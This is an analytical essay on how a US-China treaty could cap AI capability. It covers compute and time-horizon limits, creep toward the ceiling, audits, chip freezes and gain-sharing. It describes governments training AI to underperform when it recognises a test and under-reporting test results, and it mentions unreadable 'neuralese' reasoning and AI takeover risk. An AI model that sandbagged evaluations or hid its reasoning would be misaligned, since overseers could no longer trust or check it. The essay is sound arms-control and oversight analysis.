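METR had no reason to favour either result, but a government protecting its best system would. It could test the system without its usual tools, give it too little time, or train it to do worse when it recognised a test. Inspectors might catch some of this by running the tests themselves, but neither country has offered its rival that kind of access to its best models. Even honest tests cover only a sample of skills, so developers who knew which skills were tested could hold those back and improve the others.

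### Asking who does the research

A third possible limit is on how much of the work of improving AI can be done by AI itself. Negotiators might set it at half. This limit addresses the danger most directly, because an intelligence explosion would begin when AI took over AI research. But nobody has a standard way to measure AI's share of the work, and the companies rate themselves.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company had also said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. Anthropic would be well within a 50 per cent limit by the first measure and far outside it by the second. OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which is a third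 kind of measure. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and a treaty would have to define that term too.

Small errors in measuring AI's share of research work matter more as the share rises. Suppose AI does its part instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes twice as fast if AI does 50 per cent of the work, and 2.2 times as fast at 55 per cent. At 90 per cent it goes ten times as fast, and at 95 per cent twenty times. An error of five percentage points near the top of the scale could therefore hide a doubling of speed.

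The share is also easy to disguise. If a person has to approve each experiment, a company can say that people direct the research, whether the person studies the plan for a day or just clicks a button. Inspectors could time the approvals, but a company that knew this could make its staff wait before clicking.

### Five steps from compliance to the line

Suppose a treaty includes all three limits: no new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, no system with a time horizon above 40 hours, and no more than half of AI research done by AI. A country could take the following steps while complying with all three. Each gain is expressed as the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. The figures are invented but modest compared with the ranges above.

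| Step | What the country does | How it defends the step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trains a new model at exactly 10²⁴ FLOP using better methods | The model is within the cap | 3 times |
| 2 | Improves the model through many short training runs, each too small to need approval | These are security fixes and routine maintenance | 3 times |
| 3 | Gives the model tools and runs thousands of copies that check each other's work | This is deployment, which stays legal | 4 times |
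| 4 | Sets the copies to work on AI safety research, then on the company's training software | People choose the projects and approve the results | Faster research |
| 5 | Gets a test result of 60 hours, rules that the system cheated on some tasks, and reports 20 | The treaty has no agreed rule for cheating | Permission to continue |

The first three steps together are equivalent to a 36-fold increase in computation if their gains multiply fully, which they may not. The other government might have reacted to a tenfold jump, but it never sees an increase of more than fourfold. After the fifth step, the country has a system that does nearly all of its AI research while people formally approve the work. It could then start an intelligence explosion by ending those approvals.

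How far this would work depends on the treaty. MIRI's ban on research would make the first step illegal, and perhaps the fourth, though inspectors would have to prove that a better method came from forbidden research. Plan A would require companies to publish the better methods, so both countries could take the first step together. The Statement on Superintelligence would not prevent any of the five steps.

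A company can creep toward the ceiling without intending to cheat, taking each step for ordinary commercial reasons and believing that it is allowed. The rival country's companies would probably be doing the same. Each government might then avoid complaining, because if it objected to a step, it could no longer defend its own companies for taking it. The two countries could therefore approach the ceiling together, each aware of what the other was doing.

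### One bright line or many small ones

Many experts respond to this danger by calling for unambiguous limits. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed explicit red lines that would stop AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" jointly, so that they can't use the same phrase to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. His co-author Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wants only humans to authorise AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

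These lines are relatively clear because each concerns an act. A system either attacked a command network or it did not, although investigators might argue about who was responsible. A ceiling is less clear because it limits capability, which is a matter of degree. In discussing salami tactics, Schelling argued that a challenger can increase an intrusion "by imperceptible degrees" when no sharp division separates a minor trespass from a major one.

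Michael Mazarr, who edited the 1997 book on virtual nuclear arsenals, doubts that AI has any such division. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a project at RAND, he expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive in some fields long before others. He thinks this makes the transition safer, because neither country has much reason to attack the other if no single moment lets one dominate, and because leaders will see that the change is gradual. He also criticises Mutual Assured AI Malfunction because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

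Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies more resilient. This might work without a ceiling, but parts of it would weaken a ceiling. He suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure to protect it from attack, but inspectors cannot count hidden chips.

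His argument also depends on small steps in capability having small effects, but capability could rise smoothly while its consequences did not. In the arithmetic above, the small step from 90 to 95 per cent automation doubles the speed of research, and full automation could let research continue without waiting for people. Mazarr accepts that his view would have to change if "a single, profound threshold emerged". Advocates of a ban mostly believe that automated AI research is such a threshold. If they are right, the two countries could approach it gradually and still face sudden changes when they cross it.

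Chinese experts differ on this as well. Liu Chong directs a centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute linked to the Ministry of State Security. Liu thinks AI changes too quickly to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous systems, and prefers an approach that adjusts the response as the risk changes. Choi reported this in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* for the Korean news agency Newspim, citing the South China Morning Post.

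Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, is more open to red lines. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, a commentary for the Hong Kong site HK01, Li writes that in healthy competition a multilateral framework can "cap" the intensity or draw red lines. Li does not propose a cap on capability, and writes that nobody yet knows the limits of large models.

Liu's proposal is closer to a red line than it sounds. According to Choi, Liu wants the two countries to agree on how much autonomy is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. Each of these is a threshold that a rival could probe. But having several thresholds lets a government answer a small breach with a small response, which it is more likely to carry out than a large one.

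### What could stop the creep

Negotiators could create a buffer zone by setting the legal limit well below the dangerous level, so that a country could exceed the limit without reaching anything dangerous. Egypt and Israel have done this with land since 1979, when their peace treaty divided the Sinai into zones with limits on troops. Israel later agreed to let Egypt exceed some of the limits to fight insurgents, and in 2025 Israeli officials complained that Egypt had gone further than they had allowed. The two countries are still at peace, partly because extra troops in the Sinai are far from Tel Aviv.

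The buffer between a cap on AI computation and the dangerous level would shrink over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. If the cap were 100 times below the dangerous level, a developer that never broke it would use up the margin in 4.2 years with algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, 2.6 years at sixfold and 6.6 years at twofold. Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, so the two governments could not tell how much of the buffer they had left.

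The parties could lower the cap each year to keep pace with better algorithms. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a good precedent. It lets its members tighten the limits on listed chemicals without a new treaty. At first it required rich countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals, but members soon agreed to end production almost entirely.

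If efficiency improves threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years to hold capability steady. If it improves sixfold a year, the cap would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10²¹, which is less than the MIRI draft lets anyone use without approval. If the parties tightened the cap threefold a year while efficiency improved sixfold, developers at the cap would still gain the equivalent of eight times as much computation in three years.

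Lower caps are also harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they could perform 3.7 × 10²² operations in about four weeks. If the cap fell as algorithms improved, people could therefore soon reach it with unmonitored chips, unless the parties also lowered the limit on those chips.

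The United States and China would need a forum, such as a joint commission, to deal with ambiguous cases before they became crises. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss privately any complaints about their missile agreements. It settled some of them. In 1975, for example, American delegates objected to the use of a Soviet air-defence radar during missile tests, and the activity stopped soon afterwards.

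The commission had much less success with a large radar that American satellites found near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk in 1983. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, and this one was far inland. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989. That dispute took six years even though satellites could photograph the building, so a dispute over the scoring of a capability test might take as long.

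A commission suits gradual creep better than a sprint, because creep takes years. Under the 2015 Iran deal, a dispute over inspectors' access to a suspicious site could last up to 24 days. That delay would be acceptable in a dispute about training records but useless against a two-week breakout. The Iran deal's commission could settle access disputes by majority vote, but a commission of only the United States and China would need a neutral panel to break ties. Neither country has shown much interest in letting outsiders judge its AI companies.

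A commission could even speed up the creep if it approved each step separately, since each approval would become a precedent for the next. It would do better to compare each country's best systems with those the country had when the treaty began. In the example above, an inspector who compared the first model with the last would be unlikely to miss the 36-fold gain, which is easy to overlook one step at a time.

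The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing are planning would probably not catch a slow approach to the ceiling, which might cause no harm until the end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would likely focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The governments could also agree in advance on responses that do less harm to the country using them, so that small breaches would be worth punishing. In the earlier calculation, the honest country tolerated a step that made it lose 10 because it would lose 15 by punishing it. If it would lose only 5 by responding, it would respond every time. The response would still have to make the cheating country lose more than it gained from the step.

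Schelling described a response of this kind. In 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and it did. Truman did not have to attack an ally, and the pressure would have grown every day the French stayed. Two countries that supplied each other with chips, minerals or machinery could agree to suspend some deliveries after each breach. But China depends on American chips less every year, so this threat might weaken over time.

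The Iran deal had a much blunter penalty. Any remaining member could bring back all the UN sanctions within about 30 days, and no other country could veto it. The penalty was almost certain once someone asked for it, but nobody did during six years of small violations. With a scale of penalties, members might have responded earlier, though Iran could have decided that each violation was worth the penalty.

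Altman often prefers tripwires, according to slides published by NSI. One example is the Western garrison in West Berlin, which could not have stopped a Soviet attack but would have ensured that an attack drew in the United States. The slides also warn that placing a tripwire can be a provocation. For AI, inspectors living at the largest data centres could serve the same purpose, because expelling them would be obvious even if the rival's progress was hard to see. But a country can also get rid of inspectors gradually. In 2021 Iran withdrew some of the extra rights it had given nuclear inspectors, and the next year it removed some of their cameras.

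Schelling also suggested that where a government can't build a reliable tripwire, an occasional booby trap placed at random might do as well in the long run. Inspectors could apply this by choosing training runs at random and reconstructing everything that went into them, however harmless they looked. If each of the five steps had a 20 per cent chance of such an audit, there would be a 67 per cent chance of at least one audit. An audit would find the step, but the auditors would still need a rule that made it a violation, and no such rule yet exists for the fifth step in the example.

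## Where to set the ceiling and what else to limit

Audits and penalties make cheating riskier, but the terms of a treaty determine how much a cheat could gain. Negotiators would have to decide how high to set the ceiling, whether to raise it later, and whether to limit chips or software as well. They could also ask the two countries to share their research, their profits or their work on safety. Each choice changes how much a lead is worth, how long a breakout takes and how much a country gives up by complying.

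### The advantage of cheating first

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, offer a simple way to compare these choices. The guarantees would come from a security processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking a rule. In their model, a country receives 1 if both sides comply, *U* if it wins a race, and 0 if it loses or the race ends in catastrophe. If *P* is the probability of catastrophe and *w* is the chance that the first country to cheat goes on to win, a country should comply when

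*U* × (1 − *P*) × *w* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for *U* and 10 per cent for *P*. A country should then comply as long as cheating first would give it less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Two equal rivals would each have a 50 per cent chance in an open race, so a treaty could survive if cheating first raised that chance by less than 24 percentage points. But if winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit would fall to 56 per cent, and almost any head start would tempt a country to cheat.

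Even a country that is certain to win does better by complying if the risk of catastrophe is high enough. The paper puts the minimum risk at 1/*U*, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/*U*, which is one third when *U* is 1.5.

Nobody knows the values of *U* and *P*, but whatever they are, a treaty is safer if cheating first does less to improve a country's chance of winning.

### A low ceiling or a high one

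A lead just below a low ceiling gives little advantage, because the leader is still far from superintelligence. As the ceiling rises, the remaining time can shrink quickly. In Gan's model, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only about three, because better AI speeds up research and the stock of chips keeps growing.

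The next table extends Gan's equations to two countries that pause at the start of this stretch or halfway through it. It shows how long one of them would take to sprint to the end. The percentages are the cheating country's chance of winning, assuming that inspectors take ten months on average to discover a sprint. The ten months is an invented figure. A country that finishes its sprint undetected wins, and one that inspectors catch has an even chance of winning.

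| Where both countries pause | Chips double every six months: first day of the pause | Chips double every six months: after two years | No new chips: at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can automate software engineering | 18 months (58%) | 6.5 months (76%) | 32 months (52%) |
| Halfway to surpassing all human scientists | 3 months (87%) | 24 days (96%) | 7.6 months (73%) |

If the limit is 74 per cent and the number of chips keeps growing, the higher ceiling fails on the first day, while the lower one passes at first but fails before the end of the second year. Without new chips, the lower ceiling passes easily and the higher one only just. MIRI's proposed ceiling is lower than either, so a sprint from there should take longer still.

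However, a low ceiling makes complying less attractive, since both countries give up useful AI and the United States gives up its lead. If that reduced the value of complying from 1 to 0.8, the limit would drop from 74 per cent to 59 per cent. The lower ceiling would then barely pass on the first day of a pause in which chip stocks keep growing. Scher and colleagues propose reducing these losses over time by developing tamper-resistant devices for chips, which would let companies do more permitted work with fewer inspections.

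### A ceiling that both sides raise

If the two countries raise the ceiling together, each can get better AI legally by waiting. Suppose the next generation of AI is worth 10 a year. A country that cheated could gain 100 over ten years under a fixed ceiling, but only 20 if the ceiling were due to rise in two years. A rising ceiling therefore weakens the commercial motive for cheating. But it does not reduce the value of superintelligence, and each rise shortens the sprint from the ceiling to superintelligence.

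Each rise in the ceiling could also restart the race. Aghion and colleagues found that evenly matched firms try hardest when the next step is profitable, and a scheduled rise would make the next step profitable and legal. The country with more chips would probably reach the new limit a few months ahead. Training the new systems jointly, or releasing them on the same day, would remove most of that advantage.

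Rules built into chips are easier to loosen than to tighten. Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet", under which chips would start with strict rules and owners could choose whether to install each update. Owners would accept only updates that gave them more freedom, so no government would need to fear that a later rule might cripple its chips. For example, after a serious accident, the two countries might ban all large computations, then add exceptions as they learned which were safe.

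Under the ratchet, the countries could not respond to newly discovered dangers, and no one would be forced to repair a security flaw. The ratchet also conflicts with a limit on training computation, which has to fall as algorithms improve to keep capability the same.

Tightening the rules also gives governments a chance to cheat. A government could delay installing a stricter rule until its rival had done so, and would then be the only one able to break it. Aarne and Petrie would prevent this by giving each set of rules an expiry date, after which the chips would lock. But a government that had secretly freed its own chips from these controls could refuse to approve any update, and only its rival's chips would lock. These problems favour setting a low ceiling and raising it over time, rather than setting a high one and hoping to lower it.

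### Freezing software or freezing chips

Plan A would hold back software while the stock of chips grew. In his Forethought essay on dry tinder, Davidson instead proposes banning new AI chips and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. His main reason is to limit the overhang, so that a country that broke the agreement would have far fewer chips to use in a sprint. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because chips accumulate, so a complete chip freeze would stop it from shrinking as long as AI stayed at the same level. Raising the level would shorten the window, as the last column of the table shows.

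Davidson accepts that Plan A's approach would probably produce safer AI. With plenty of chips, developers can get more capability by running very large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can check for signs of trouble. With few chips, developers would have to rely more on smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal strings of numbers that people cannot read. Davidson calls this difference "a big deal".

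He replies that developers will eventually have to learn to control neuralese systems. Otherwise the forbidden methods will remain available to anyone willing to break the rules, although a trustworthy AI might be able to enforce a permanent ban. Under Plan A, developers would build a very capable AI that people could understand and let it solve the problem, whereas under Davidson's alternative they would have to solve it with help from a weaker AI.

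Davidson leans towards starting with software because he thinks it would be easier to change course. If the two countries found they could not trust neuralese models, they could build more chips, though this would take time. If they started with chips and then found they could not detect cheating fast enough, they would have to destroy enormously valuable data centres and factories, which he doubts they would do.

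According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, reversibility is also one of Plan A's principles, because governments would destroy the chips built under the deal if it failed. Governments could do this but would be very reluctant to. Davidson's approach makes it easier to change the plan, but every improvement in software would be permanent, because nobody can make researchers forget an algorithm.

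Software also spreads more easily than chips, so a hidden project could steal an improved algorithm and use it immediately. Davidson suggests improving security and favoring algorithms that work only at very large scale. Companies could also design their software and chips together, so that the best software runs badly on anyone else's hardware.

A chip freeze might slow software as well, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another, who had worked on the scenario, proposed "Plan A*", which would slow algorithmic progress by restricting the supply of chips, and thought it could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. Neither participant gave a calculation for these figures, and a much more efficient algorithm could undo the plan.

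Each approach would require one country to give up more than the other. A freeze at today's numbers would leave the United States with about ten times as much computing power as China, and Beijing would probably refuse to make that gap permanent. Plan A would reduce the ratio to less than two to one, so Washington would have more reason to object.

### Publishing the research

Plan A would require nearly complete openness in AI research. As described in an essay by a METR employee in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, anyone could see the training code, test results and model designs that a company's own researchers could see, and could run the same experiments. The finished models and customers' data would stay protected.

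The METR employee had recently helped assess the risks of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, so it could not simply ask them to describe their training. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss all the answers. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

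Open research would make it much harder to creep past a ceiling. The treaty would not need a precise rule for every case, because rival companies' researchers would see each step and could object to anything that broke the spirit of the agreement. The United States could not build a secret lead in software at its declared sites.

But publication would also help a hidden project, which could use everyone else's discoveries without publishing its own. It would always have the latest public methods and need only the last few steps. The METR employee concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The essay predicts that governments will settle for a weaker system that relies on outside auditors.

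One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion wanted the opposite policy, with legal penalties for spreading advanced AI research. The United States has long restricted publication on military radar and nuclear weapons. The participant argued that stopping the spread of research would slow everyone down, because AI had advanced mostly through laboratories sharing their ideas, as Google did with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

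A member of the AI Futures Project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient route to superintelligence, and either could then use it without the other knowing. Secrecy would therefore keep dangerous methods from smaller groups but not from the two countries most able to use them.

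### Sharing the gains

Tan argues that sharing the prize could close the "suicide region", in which each country deploys a dangerous system because coming second would be worse. A treaty could contain a "windfall clause" that gave the country in second place a share *S* of the winner's gains. Deploying first would then be better than coming second only when the prize was worth more than

*I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π],

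where *I* is the cost of deployment and π is the probability that the AI is safe. With the numbers used earlier (*I* of 10 and π of 0.8), the threshold is 12.5 with no sharing, 25 if the follower gets a quarter and 62.5 if it gets 40 per cent. If the gains are split equally, neither country has any reason to hurry.

A small share therefore does little. Tan calculates that the share needed to close the suicide region is

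(1 − π)*D* / [*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*],

where *D* is the harm a disaster would do to each country. With a *D* of 200, the follower would have to receive 44 per cent. Doubling the harm to 400 raises the figure to 47 per cent.

A promise to share the gains from superintelligence is least reliable when other countries need it most, because the winner would have to keep it after winning. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse, and nobody could force it to share.

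Sharing should work better below the ceiling, where neither country could safely ignore the other. In the Tullock example, leadership in legal AI was worth 20 and each country spent 5 to win it. If the loser received 30 per cent of the 20, winning would be worth only 8 more than losing, and each would spend 2. Both would have less reason to push close to the ceiling, though this would also reduce the amount of useful AI they produce.

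Tan also considers making a developer post a bond that it would lose if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. To make the developer account for the harm to both sides, the bond would have to equal 2*D*, which Tan admits no company or government could afford. A smaller bond would still help. Plan A's hostage data centres are such a bond, although the country that collects it would lose its own data centres too.

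### Matching safety research

Gan proposes that the two countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In the main example, cooperation then lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

In Gan's simulations, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. Raising the follower's rate to match the leader's reduces the chance of a catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan applies the same reduction to the game between the two governments, which lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each government is then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay for more monitoring, so it can manage with a response window of 5.4 months instead of 6.9. The extension remains viable as long as checking the safety work raises the cost of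 monitoring by less than 27 per cent.

The result depends on Gan's assumption that the extra research makes only cooperation safer. That may be wrong, because researchers would not forget what they had learned if one country broke the agreement. If the same knowledge also made a breakout and a race one-third less risky, both would become more attractive, and the critical window would rise to about 12.6 months. That is longer than the 12 months available on the first day, so the two governments would never agree. Even a 10 per cent cut in those risks would cancel the whole extension. Matched safety research would still make the world safer, but it might not make the treaty last longer.

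### Comparing the options

The next table compares the options by how much cheating would raise the cheat's chance of winning. The ratings are the author's judgement and do not come from any of the papers.

| Option | Value of a lead | Time a breakout takes | Cost of complying | First cheat's gain in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling | Small | Long | High | Small |
| High ceiling | Large | Short | Low | Large |
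| Fixed ceiling | Steady | Shortens only if chips or methods pile up | Rises as forgone benefits add up | Steady if chips are limited |
| Ceiling both sides raise | Renewed at each rise | Shorter after each rise | Falls over time | Grows with each rise |
| Software frozen, chips grow | Mostly a lead in chips | Shortens every year | Moderate, and higher for the United States | Large and growing |
| Chips frozen, software advances slowly | Mostly a lead in software | Long at first | High, and higher for China | Small at first |
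| All research published | Small at declared sites | Little changed | High for companies and the United States | Smaller for the leader, larger for the follower |
| Gains shared | Small below the ceiling | Unchanged | Moderate for the leader | Unchanged, but winning is worth less |
| Matched safety research | Little changed | Unchanged | Low | Unchanged, but complying is worth more |

A low ceiling combined with a limit on chips does best. Both countries would still have to accept the losses, and sharing the gains from legal AI might help persuade them. Publishing research fits better with a chip limit than with Plan A's growing stock of chips, because a hidden project would have less hardware for using the published methods.

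### Whether equal terms would strengthen China

Several of these options would help China catch up, and Plan A would do so deliberately. It would spread power across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, instead of letting one project build an overwhelming lead. Davidson worries that if the deal then failed, China would have nearly caught up in chips and algorithms and would have a stronger industrial base. He thinks China could plausibly become dominant, and that this would probably end in a single global dictatorship.

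Suppose each country's chance of winning an open race equals its share of their combined research speed, using Gan's square-root rule for chips. The United States would have a 76 per cent chance with the shares of computing power assumed before the deal, and a 57 per cent chance with the 2040 shares under Plan A. On Aarne and Petrie's values, the United States should refuse the deal if an open race carried a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, because racing would be worth 1.03 to it and complying 1. At a 20 per cent risk, it should sign only if the deal has less than a 28 per cent chance of failing. At a 30 per cent risk, it could accept a 50 per cent chance of failure.

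If governments destroyed the chips built under the deal, as Plan A intends, the American chance of winning would return to about 76 per cent, and Washington would be little worse off than if it had never signed. Davidson agrees that this would help, but China would keep the published algorithms and probably its improved chip technology. He also doubts that a government would destroy the chips. He still does not consider the objection decisive, because he thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it would raise the chance of Chinese dominance.

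Another possible answer is to make the terms less equal. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country behind could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join. If the United States had an 80 per cent chance of winning and the risk were 10 per cent, racing would be worth 1.08 to it, compared with 1 for an equal treaty, so it would need terms worth at least 8 per cent more. China, with a 20 per cent chance, would value racing at only 0.27, so it should accept much less than equal terms.

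Governments may not see it that way. Japan left the naval treaties because it would no longer accept a smaller share. A treaty that kept the present ratio of US to Chinese chips would give the United States more reason to sign and China more reason to leave later.
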